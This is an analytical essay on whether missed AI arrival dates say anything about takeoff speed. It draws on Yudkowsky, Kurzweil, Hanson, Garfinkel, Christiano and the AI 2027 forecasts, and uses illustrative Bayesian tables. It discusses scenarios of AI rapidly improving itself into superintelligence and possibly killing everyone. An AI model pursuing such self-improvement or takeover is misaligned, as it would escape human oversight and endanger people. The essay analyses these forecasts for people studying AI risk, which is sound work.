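Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support one another. Under these claims, accelerating technology eventually lets people create smarter minds. Those minds make the future stranger than anything people have known, and they also improve technology, including the technology of making minds, which adds to the acceleration.

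The strong claims conflict about the period after smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky's example was someone who extends Moore's law beyond that point to make predictions about 2099. Doing so contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out predictions about a world run by smarter minds. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress would outpace Moore's law once minds worked at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

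On Kurzweil's chart, $1,000 buys 10⁴² calculations a second by 2080, and continuing the curve gives a still larger number for 2099. Anyone who accepts the strong Event Horizon claim cannot give a number. A believer in the intelligence explosion would expect machines to pass Kurzweil's figure decades earlier. But by 2099 the two forecasts might agree again, because Kurzweil expected technology to get very close to the physical limits of computing, and an intelligence explosion would run into the same limits. The forecasts differ more clearly in the years just after human-level AI. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, a short doubling series would be over by 2031, when Kurzweil's era of consolidation would hardly have begun.

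These conflicts arise only once smarter-than-human AI exists. A forecaster can consistently use a hardware curve to date the first such AI and then switch to the feedback argument for what follows. Vinge did roughly this with his window of 2005 to 2030. His estimate of a month or two is harder to reconcile with his own school's strong claim that nobody can predict the period after such AI arrives.

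Even the strong Intelligence Explosion claim doesn't by itself imply a fast takeoff. If each improvement leads to more than one other, growth is sustained, but its speed depends on how long each step takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. With the same factor and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same arithmetic applies to any process of this kind, though Yudkowsky wasn't arguing that intelligence behaves like uranium. In the 2007 essay, the speed comes from the separate assumption that progress will run on the timescale of transistors.

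In 2013 Yudkowsky also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general acceleration in the economy or technology, which people often call a "Singularity" too. His example was a model by Hanson in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, so companies can turn computers into skilled workers and the world economy doubles within months. Hanson's model includes no mind smarter than the smartest existing person, and it doesn't cover whether such a mind could invent a still smarter one. The economy could therefore grow enormously without a takeoff to superintelligence. A takeoff could also end before it visibly affected the economy, if it happened within a week on one project's computers.

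By then Yudkowsky no longer treated the date as something he could work out. He still defended a hard takeoff, but he listed the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't.

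## Missed dates as evidence against fast takeoff

Yudkowsky gave up his dates but kept his belief in a hard takeoff. A critic could object that he had been wrong about the dates and was probably wrong about the hard takeoff too. Whether this is fair depends on what kind of claim each one was. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions about AI into four types, including timelines and scenarios. A timeline gives a date for a milestone, such as "superintelligence by 2010." A scenario claims that if one thing happens, another will follow, such as "superintelligence will follow human-level AI within weeks."

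A timeline for human-level AI is wrong if its date passes without it. The missed date can't refute a fast takeoff, though in some circumstances it can make one less likely. Takeoff speed can be tested only after human-level AI arrives. In 2010 there was no such AI, so nobody could check whether superintelligence would follow it within weeks.

It is hard to find a clear example of anyone arguing that the missed dates refute fast takeoff. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, questioned the motives behind the dates. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's date was much too early. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, came closest, but he treated Yudkowsky's missed dates and belief in fast takeoff as separate mistakes.

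### Dates within a lifetime

In 2007 Kelly suggested that forecasters tend to choose dates they can hope to live to see. He named the idea after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the author Joel Garreau. The "Maes-Garreau point" is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and Kelly's law is that most hopeful predictions about future technology fall no later than that date.

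AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, explains in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, then compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who told Kelly about this, recalled that the years matched for every person, but nobody kept the original data.

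Kelly then made his own small collection of forecasts, and readers complained about its quality. He had listed a single year for each person, even those who had given a range. Yudkowsky appeared under 2005, the earliest year in his range of 2005 to 2020. Bostrom appeared under 2004, although he had spread his probability across the whole century and beyond. AI Impacts concluded that the collection supported only a much weaker claim, that many people expect AI within their lifetime.

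A larger collection did not support the law. Armstrong and colleagues used 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. If people chose dates to suit their own lifespans, older forecasters should have predicted much shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait in this dataset (−0.017). More noticeably, over a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. This pattern appeared among experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed.

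The law might still hold for predictions of mind copying or the Singularity, since people might hope that either would save them from death. The forecasters discussed so far don't all fit it equally well. Good, born in 1916, expected an ultraintelligent machine by the time he was 84, which fits the law. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, would have been only about forty at the end of his range.

Even if people's predicted dates matched their lifespans perfectly, that would be evidence only about how they choose dates. Wishful thinking could also affect their beliefs about takeoff speed, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 and death in 2045 needs a takeoff of less than five years to live to see the singularity. But that would be a reason to distrust the person's view of takeoff whether or not any predicted date had passed.

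Kelly had also criticised Kurzweil's arguments about exponential growth. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that "singularity" referred to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. That definition makes a missed date harder to establish. Anyone can tell that computing speed did not become infinite in 2025, but people could disagree for years about whether the future had become too hard to foresee.

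### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that progress towards understanding the human mind was too slow and irregular for a singularity by 2045, Kurzweil's date. Scientists who study a natural system in more depth usually find that they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

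AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software.

- Researchers could understand the brain in detail, but brain science advances irregularly and doesn't seem to be accelerating exponentially.
- They could copy a brain, but a good scan is not enough without knowing how the parts behave.
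- They could build something equivalent from scratch, but AI research seemed far from doing this, and the complexity brake applies there too.

Every step of Allen and Greaves's argument is about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2045. They accepted that a singularity "might one day occur" and wrote of software that could "spark" it, which is compatible with a very fast takeoff. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a report on their article, also described the debate as being about when the Singularity would happen, not what would come after it.

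The LessWrong post *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* recommended the article. One reader criticised the poster for introducing the words "won't be happening on schedule", and would have preferred "a singularity" to "the singularity". A late arrival is a failure only for people who had accepted the schedule, and Kurzweil's was one of several.

Allen and Greaves could also have used their complexity brake to argue against fast takeoff, since whatever makes research harder for people might make it harder for machines too. Suppose, for illustration, that the first level of understanding takes one year and each later level takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Ten levels would then take 113 years, instead of the ten they would take if each needed the same work. If human-level AI needs those ten levels, the next level would take human researchers another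 58 years.

If machines take over the research at human speed, and each new level doubles their thinking speed, the levels take 58 years, then 43, then 32, and the whole series takes about 231 years. In that case, a brake strong enough to delay human-level AI by a century would also make takeoff extremely slow. But if the machines started out a thousand times faster than human researchers, they would finish the same series in twelve weeks. The brake therefore affects both the arrival date and the speed of takeoff, but its effect on speed depends heavily on how much faster than humans the machines are when they begin.

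Kurzweil's answer was almost entirely about the date. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and did not seem to have read his 2005 book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes much of the rest of the reply. Allen and Greaves had objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law. Kurzweil replied that physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely, even though nobody can predict the path of one particle in it. He thought the overall trend in technology was likewise predictable, even though individual projects were not.

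They had also objected that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil agreed that this was true of a single technology. Engineers in the 1950s could not keep shrinking vacuum tubes forever, but as they approached the limit, the pressure to find a replacement grew, and computing kept improving. This is a reasonable defence of a hardware trend, but it is much less convincing for brain science, where nobody had shown a comparable trend in understanding.

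Kurzweil and his critics, Allen and Greaves, all expected knowledge of the brain to play a large part in creating human-level AI. Developers instead built the language models of the 2020s by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, without a detailed theory of human cognition. This weakens Allen and Greaves's argument for a late date, but it also means that AI progressed by a different route than Kurzweil expected. Neither result shows how long a takeoff would last.

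### Garfinkel and the question of trust

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people should be wary of simply adopting Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger from AI. By then Yudkowsky thought it virtually certain that AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record showed a tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence.

Garfinkel divided his examples into two groups. The "fairly clearcut" ones were Yudkowsky's failed predictions about nanotechnology and his own team's AI. Fast takeoff was among the "somewhat disputable" ones, which nobody could yet show to be wrong. Garfinkel argued against fast takeoff separately, mainly by pointing to the computing power and data that AI had turned out to need.

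Garfinkel treated the missed dates as evidence about Yudkowsky's judgment. That evidence is relevant to anyone who believes in a fast takeoff because Yudkowsky does, but much less relevant to someone who has examined the argument from self-improvement and finds it convincing, because his poor record doesn't make the argument's premises less likely to be true.

Records and qualifications can also mislead. Armstrong and colleagues compared the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The organisers included some of the world's leading experts on computing, while Dreyfus had no background in AI, so by any reasonable measure people should have trusted the organisers more. The organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts.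 Dreyfus noticed that early successes in AI tended to lead to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade too.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while people who never make large claims have no large mistakes to find. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still take his overall view seriously. In one of his examples, a reader who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be would lower a claim Yudkowsky holds at 90% to 45%. Applied to a fast takeoff, this correction would make the claim much less likely but would not refute it.

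Another commenter objected that exact probabilities matter for decisions. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the probability is 50%, it does so in half of cases. So a funder who adopts an overconfident estimate could make a very expensive mistake, even if the reasoning behind it contains valuable ideas.

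Some readers thought it unfair to bring up predictions that Yudkowsky had made at about twenty, and compared them to a bad school essay. Garfinkel answered that people don't usually found an organisation and spend years acting on a school essay. This is a good reason to count the predictions against Yudkowsky's early judgment, but it doesn't make them evidence about how machines improve.

One defender of hard takeoff did not use the record of missed dates. The defender argued that general intelligence has given humans enormous power and that human thinking is full of well-known flaws, so a machine without those flaws would very probably surpass people quickly. This argument supports the view that intelligence can go far beyond human level, but it doesn't show how quickly a machine would get there.

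In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel stated his criticism of fast takeoff more carefully. He thought the arguments available in the early and mid-2000s had too many gaps to justify great confidence, but he did not claim that researchers had since agreed on a slow takeoff. These gaps would have been just as serious if Yudkowsky had never named a date.

### What the calendar shows by itself

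A simple calculation shows when a missed date counts against fast takeoff. The probabilities are illustrative. Suppose that in 1999 someone thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2000 to 2049. They also give even odds to an instant takeoff and a 20-year one, and think the speed is independent of the arrival date.

At the start of 2010 there is no superintelligence. If takeoff takes no time, there was an 80% chance of this, because ten of the fifty possible years have passed. If takeoff takes 20 years, there was a 100% chance, because even an AI that arrived in 2000 would not become superintelligent until 2020. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of a fast takeoff:

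(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The missed date has lowered the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 44%, because human-level AI might have arrived in, say, 2005 and still be in the middle of a slow takeoff.

But the person can also see that there is no human-level AI. The chance of that was 80% whether takeoff is fast or slow, since the length of takeoff doesn't affect when it begins, so the probability of a fast takeoff goes back to 50%.

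| What the person sees | Chance of this with a takeoff of no time | Chance of this with a 20-year takeoff | New probability of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence by 2010 | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| No superintelligence by 2020 | 60% | 100% | 38% |
| No human-level AI by 2010 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| No human-level AI by 2020 | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Someone who looks only for superintelligence will find fast takeoff less and less likely as the years pass, but they would not change their mind at all if they also looked for human-level AI. Early forecasters often gave one date for "the Singularity" without saying when human-level AI would come, which makes it easy to look only for superintelligence and mistake a late start for a slow takeoff.

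### A premise behind both claims

The calculation assumes that the person's reasons for the date are unrelated to their reasons for the speed, but Yudkowsky's overlapped. In 2001 he moved his date forward partly because he thought a small team could build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers. By 2005, in a passage that Garfinkel quotes, he expected his theory of AI to save so much time that the project might need only a few brilliant people. When he described an intelligence explosion in 2008, he again imagined a small team with "some new deep insights".

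These views share the premise that a few insights and small computers are enough for human-level AI. If so, AI could arrive early, since nobody would have to wait for enormous machines. Takeoff could also be fast, because an AI that had one more insight could use it immediately on the hardware it already had.

Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that the premise has a 50% chance of being true.

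| | If the premise is true | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human-level AI by 2010 | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 90% | 30% |
| Probability of this case at first | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of this case after no human-level AI by 2010 | 34% | 66% |

The overall probability of a fast takeoff starts at 60%, halfway between 90% and 30%. The missed date makes the premise less likely, because the chance of a miss was 95% if the premise is false and only 50% if it is true. The overall probability of a fast takeoff therefore falls to 51%.

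This inference from a missed date to a slower takeoff is legitimate, but how much the probability should change depends on how strongly the premise supports an early date. The missed date would have lowered the probability of a fast takeoff to 33% if the premise had made human-level AI by 2010 95% likely, but only to 57% if the premise had made it 20% likely.

The last figure may be the most realistic for a forecast that depends on insight. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that people can solve by "grind", meaning hard work with a fairly predictable result, from those that need new and unexpected ideas. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Predicting an insight is more like predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years when they wrote. If human-level AI needs only a few insights,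 they could come in any decade, so the absence of AI in one decade is weak evidence that the premise is false.

In 2001 Yudkowsky said that his team would probably succeed around 2008 or 2010. Missing that date should have lowered his confidence in the premise more than it would for someone who expected insights at unpredictable times.

In the example, completely disproving the premise would still leave a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, because some arguments for a fast takeoff don't depend on that premise. A machine might think much faster than a person, or make thousands of copies of itself, even if building it took people decades of work and a huge data centre. Someone who had rejected the premise from the start would have estimated 30% all along.

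Hanson's historical model connects date and speed more tightly. It uses the timing of past transformations, such as the arrival of farming and industry, to predict both when the next one will come and how fast growth will then be. If the next transformation came centuries late, the pattern would be wrong, and we would have little reason to trust its prediction of speed. Armstrong and colleagues doubted the pattern because the dates that produced it may owe a lot to chance. The industrial revolution could plausibly have begun with the ancient Greeks, or much later than it did if Europe had lacked coal.

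### Spare hardware works in the other direction

A missed date can make a fast takeoff more likely. If the software for human-level AI arrives 20 years late and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, ten extra doublings let the same money buy 1,024 times as much computing. A project that could have afforded to run one human-level AI in 2010 could run about a thousand in 2030, or run fewer of them faster.

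Suppose human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2010 and an 80% chance of arriving later. The chance of a fast takeoff is 40% if it arrives before 2010 and 55% if it arrives later, because of spare hardware. The overall probability of a fast takeoff is then 52%. If 2010 passes without human-level AI, only the later arrival remains possible, and the probability rises to 55%. These figures are invented too, but they show that a missed date can raise the probability of a fast takeoff rather than lower it.

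Spare hardware can make a fast takeoff more likely, offsetting doubts about a shared premise. In the earlier example, the missed date lowered the probability of a fast takeoff from 60% to 51%. To cancel that fall, spare hardware would have to raise the probability of a fast takeoff given a false premise from 30% to about 44%.

Whether the first human-level AI would have enough spare hardware for a fast takeoff depends on why the forecast was wrong. If human-level AI needs many insights rather than a few, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for them, and a large surplus can build up. If it needs very large computers, somebody may build it as soon as one becomes affordable, with little computing power to spare. The AI of the 2020s looks more like the second case, since its developers have generally trained their best systems on as much hardware as they could get.

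Even then, some hardware would be available for a takeoff. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the first human-level AI could run many copies as soon as training finished. This surplus would exist even if human-level AI arrived on time.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to their disagreement about takeoff speed in 2008, ten years after their first exchange. Garfinkel describes the main points of the debate. Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team of programmers combines its own insights with published research and, after working for a while, creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion.

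Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on how large a jump he predicted, and suggested a growth in economic output of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded wrong except for the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected "some number of years" of work to push the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, and more after it. If the critical point is near human level, the years of work before it affect the arrival date, and only the growth after it is part of takeoff.

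Garfinkel lists four of Yudkowsky's main reasons for thinking that a few insights could have such an effect:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer operating system, judging by the principles that scientists have worked out.
- Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky attributed to a small improvement in the brain's architecture.
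- Natural selection is a simple process, but it managed to produce the human mind.

None of these reasons involves a particular year, so the passing of 2010 had no effect on them, though they have other weaknesses. The comparison with chimpanzees is the most relevant to speed, because it suggests that a small change in design can have a very large effect. But evolution took millions of years to make the change, and humans then took many thousands of years to develop science, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly someone can find a better design.

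Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both argued from the small size of the genome, Kurzweil about AI's arrival date and Yudkowsky about the speed of takeoff. In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain, too little for every circuit to be unique. He concluded that most of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections must follow repeated patterns, which would make the brain easier to understand in time for his forecast. Yudkowsky argued that because the genome is so small, a few insights might suffice for a sudden takeoff. Both arguments have the same gap, because a short design can take a very long time to find. A combination lock's code may be only six digits long, but it is slow to find if the only way is to try every possibility.

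Garfinkel also argued that even if fewer than ten million lines of code could produce a human-equivalent mind, computing power might still be the main obstacle. The genome is a compact design for a newborn's brain, which can't do AI research. It leaves out everything a person learns, and Kurzweil acknowledged that experience adds a significant amount of information.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning knowledge or data. Garfinkel judged that later progress fit Hanson's view better, because huge amounts of both had been central to it. But Hanson had not foreseen deep learning either, and he had praised Cyc, a collection of hand-written facts that Garfinkel considers a dead end. Garfinkel also thought some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's.

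AI's need for computing power and data is strong evidence against the scenario in which a group secretly builds superintelligence in a basement. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from large organisations with enormous data centres, and a group that wanted to build a competing system in secret would first have to obtain a great deal of hardware. AI was also already affecting daily life and work before any takeoff to superintelligence.

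A missed date is weaker evidence about the length of takeoff. If every improved version of an AI needs a three-month training run, ten versions take two and a half years, however quickly the AI can think of improvements, which would be a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definition. But the AI might find ways to shorten the training, or to improve a finished system without starting again. The estimate that fully automated AI development could produce dramatically better systems within months already assumes a fixed amount of computing power, so expensive hardware alone doesn't rule out a hard takeoff.

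Direct evidence of this kind also makes the missed dates less useful. In the shared-premise example, the failure to reach human-level AI by 2010 lowered the probability of a fast takeoff from 60% to 51% because it cast some doubt on the premise that small computers would be enough. Anyone who learns for certain that the premise is false should lower that probability to 30%, regardless of when, or whether, Yudkowsky had predicted AI would arrive.

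## Gradual progress as evidence against early arrival

The opposite inference, from speed to date, is that since AI will not take off suddenly, superintelligence is not near. A longer takeoff does delay superintelligence, but only by the length of the takeoff, and it gives no reason to expect human-level AI any later. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a soft takeoff lasting five years would still produce superintelligence by 2035.

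Gradual progress before human-level AI is even weaker evidence for a late date. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2021 debate, gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its makers get a paper into a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress is the same in both years, and the AI takes less than two and a half years to get from 5 to 66.

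Few people state the inference outright, but Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk, came close in January 2026. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he said that many people had moved their timelines further out as they realised how "jagged" AI's performance was, meaning good at some tasks and poor at others. He added that people were starting to see the "enormous inertia in the real world" that would delay complete societal change. Jagged performance is a reason to expect human-level AI later, while inertia is a reason to expect society to change slowly whenever that AI arrives. The two points read like one argument for a later date when they appear together in a news story.

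### Slow spread through the economy

Murray's point about inertia is stronger if the date that matters is when the effects arrive. Astral Codex Ten describes the sceptics' case with a thought experiment about taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if the Romans were willing, they would need centuries to build the coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries before they could start on the bomber. A superintelligent AI might likewise design a starship in seconds, but the factories needed to make it would take a very long time to build. On this argument, people could build superintelligence in 2031 and still find the world of 2035 fairly familiar.

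Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares views of takeoff speed by holding the arrival date fixed. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as materials, batteries and robotics, then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On a fast view, AI improves itself for some months, then takes months or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On what she calls a slow view, AI first has to automate the physical work of making chips and computers, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect research to speed up only modestly or not at all.

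Many of those sceptics now expect what they call artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years, or even five. They reject the takeoff, but they don't infer a late arrival from gradual change. Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines often have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes their takeoff look longer than it is. If a mild AGI arrives in 2027, an AI that can do research arrives in 2035, and superintelligence arrives in 2037, the takeoff lasts ten years counted from the mild AGI and two counted from the AI that can do research.

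The slow spread of AI's effects doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive late. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed" (how quickly AI improves) from "impact takeoff speed" (how quickly its effects on the world grow). According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thinks an AI catastrophe could come before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. Governments have to approve the cars, but an AI company doesn't need their approval for each improvement to its own models. If regulation delays the modest effects but not the research, the change will look more sudden to everyone outside the company.

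Slow adoption could still delay human-level AI, because developers would earn less and buy fewer computers. In the slides' model, AI that does more work attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. Adoption hasn't been slow in programming, though. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

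### "Slow" sounds like "late"

A slow AI takeoff can transform the world sooner than a fast one if it starts earlier, but when people ask how soon something will happen, "slow" sounds like "late". In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slow takeoff, in which change builds up over some years, was more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. He thought a slow takeoff would make AI's effects larger at an earlier date.

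Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally takes around 25 years to double. The test does not depend on the date, so a doubling from 2030 to 2034 would pass as easily as one from 2130 to 2134. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

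Yudkowsky rejected the inference that a slightly worse machine would have slightly smaller effects. His example was chimpanzees, whose brains are much like human brains but who can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could suddenly make a large difference. AI companies are trying to make their products useful, he argued, so they should find such changes early. His reply explains why evolution might be a poor guide to AI progress, and the commercial success of AI well below human level fits his view. But neither rules out a later improvement with much larger effects.

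Tom Davidson's 2023 model shows how misleading the word "slow" can be. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months after that. Some people had called this kind of forecast a slow takeoff, but Davidson considered the term a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Nearly all of Davidson's three years come before human-level AI. Measured from human level, his takeoff lasts a year at most, and much of his range is a hard takeoff by LessWrong's definition.

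The terms "gradual" and "sudden" avoid the suggestion of lateness that comes with "slow" and "fast", but "gradual" can still refer to the approach to human-level AI, the takeoff or the spread of AI's effects.

### Why gradual might mean sooner

Christiano's view also suggests the opposite inference, that a gradual takeoff brings human-level AI earlier than a sudden one if the AI is equally hard to build in both cases. In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI is already useful, helps with the research, and attracts money and people. Researchers have to do nearly all the work themselves if takeoff is sudden, because AI gives them little help until it reaches some threshold.

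Suppose that in 2020 researchers working without help from AI were 30 years away from human-level AI, so they would reach it in 2050. If AI doubles their pace once half the work is done, the first half takes 15 years and the second takes 7.5, so they reach it in mid-2042. The gradual takeoff that follows would have to last more than 7.5 years for superintelligence to arrive later than it would with a sudden takeoff in 2050.

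Yudkowsky objected in September 2021 that this comparison holds fixed the year when superintelligence becomes reachable, which the two sides disagree about. That year and the speed of takeoff both depend on how intelligence grows with effort. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come further in the future. He thought a correct graph would show the slow-takeoff curve starting to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaching the top after it.

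The third row of this table describes the kind of person Yudkowsky had in mind, who thinks the whole problem is twice as hard.

| View in 2020 | Work left at an unaided pace | Human-level AI | Takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 30 years | 2050 | 1 month | 2050 |
| Gradual, same difficulty | 30 years | mid-2042 | 5 years | mid-2047 |
| Gradual, twice as difficult | 60 years | 2065 | 5 years | 2070 |

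Both arguments are correct, but they compare different things. The argument for an earlier date compares two ways one problem could unfold, while Yudkowsky was comparing people who disagree about the problem. Someone who learns only that takeoff will be gradual can't tell whether to move their forecast earlier or later. They should expect human-level AI sooner if they learned this by seeing weak AI speed up research, but later if they learned it by seeing each improvement take much more work than the last.

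### AI 2027 and its two forecasts

In April 2025, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his team published AI 2027, a scenario that combined an early arrival date with a hard takeoff, as many of the forecasts before 2002 had. In the story, AI automates coding in March 2027, and in one ending superintelligence exists by December. But the team forecast the date and the speed in separate documents.

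Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One method extended a trend in AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured in skilled human time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found this trend. The other method estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added time for skills those tasks don't test, such as handling enormous programs. Each forecaster used both methods, and the four resulting medians were 2027 or 2028. After allowing for what the forecasting models left out, Jurkovic's overall median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The median from a group of professional forecasters was 2033. All three overall medians were later than 2027,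 the year in the scenario's title.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed in *Takeoff Forecast* that the coder would arrive in March 2027, and estimated what would happen next. For each stage, they asked how long people would need to reach the next one without AI or more computing power, and how much AI would speed up the research.

| Stage | Median date | Years of human work to the next stage | Speed-up from AI |
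|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

Nineteen years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The forecast gives four months because the speed-up grows during the stage. Altogether, 118 years of human work take 13 months in the model. The superhuman AI researcher is closest to human-level AI as defined here, so takeoff lasts about nine months and counts as hard. But the forecasters were very unsure. Their 80% range for superintelligence was June 2027 to after 2100, which leaves at least a 10% chance that it would take more than seventy years.

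None of this supports the date of March 2027, because the calculation assumes it.

### How the dates moved and what the press reported

In December 2025 the team, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced both forecasts with the *AI Futures Model*, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. In the comparison that gives a five-year delay, about two years come from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. This estimate quantifies the gradual-takeoff argument that less help from early AI means a later arrival.

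The new model also predicted a slower takeoff, for a different reason. The team used a new method to estimate how quickly AI would improve its "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the old model, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if better taste were the only source of improvement. Yudkowsky's doubling series used the same kind of ratio, set at one half. With a ratio above one, the series never ends in a finite time, but the new model also includes growing computing power, which shortens the takeoff.

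Newspapers concentrated on the dates. The Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline", moving autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and putting superintelligence in 2034. The Independent also reported that key milestones would take longer. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers, including The Independent and the Guardian, had compared what was once the single most likely year with the result of putting median values into a new model. The newspapers had also attributed results that used Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo.

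A fairer comparison uses medians for the same milestone. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved back about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035. Kokotajlo's median had shifted much more between 2018 and the end of 2022, from around 2070 to 2027. The team noted that takeoff was at least as important to forecast as arrival dates but got far less attention. They still discussed mainly dates, because the articles had focused on them.

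In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had been improving faster than they expected at long programming tasks. They hardly changed their forecasts of takeoff speed. Later that year, they moved their dates slightly earlier again. They also predicted a somewhat slower takeoff because the forecasting model now included the time needed to retrain an AI after each set of improvements.

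| Revision | Arrival date | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later for automated coding | Slower |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Almost unchanged |
| Later in 2026 | Slightly earlier | Somewhat slower |

A reader who assumed that every later arrival date meant a slower takeoff would have been right about the first revision by luck and wrong about the others.

### What an early arrival would show

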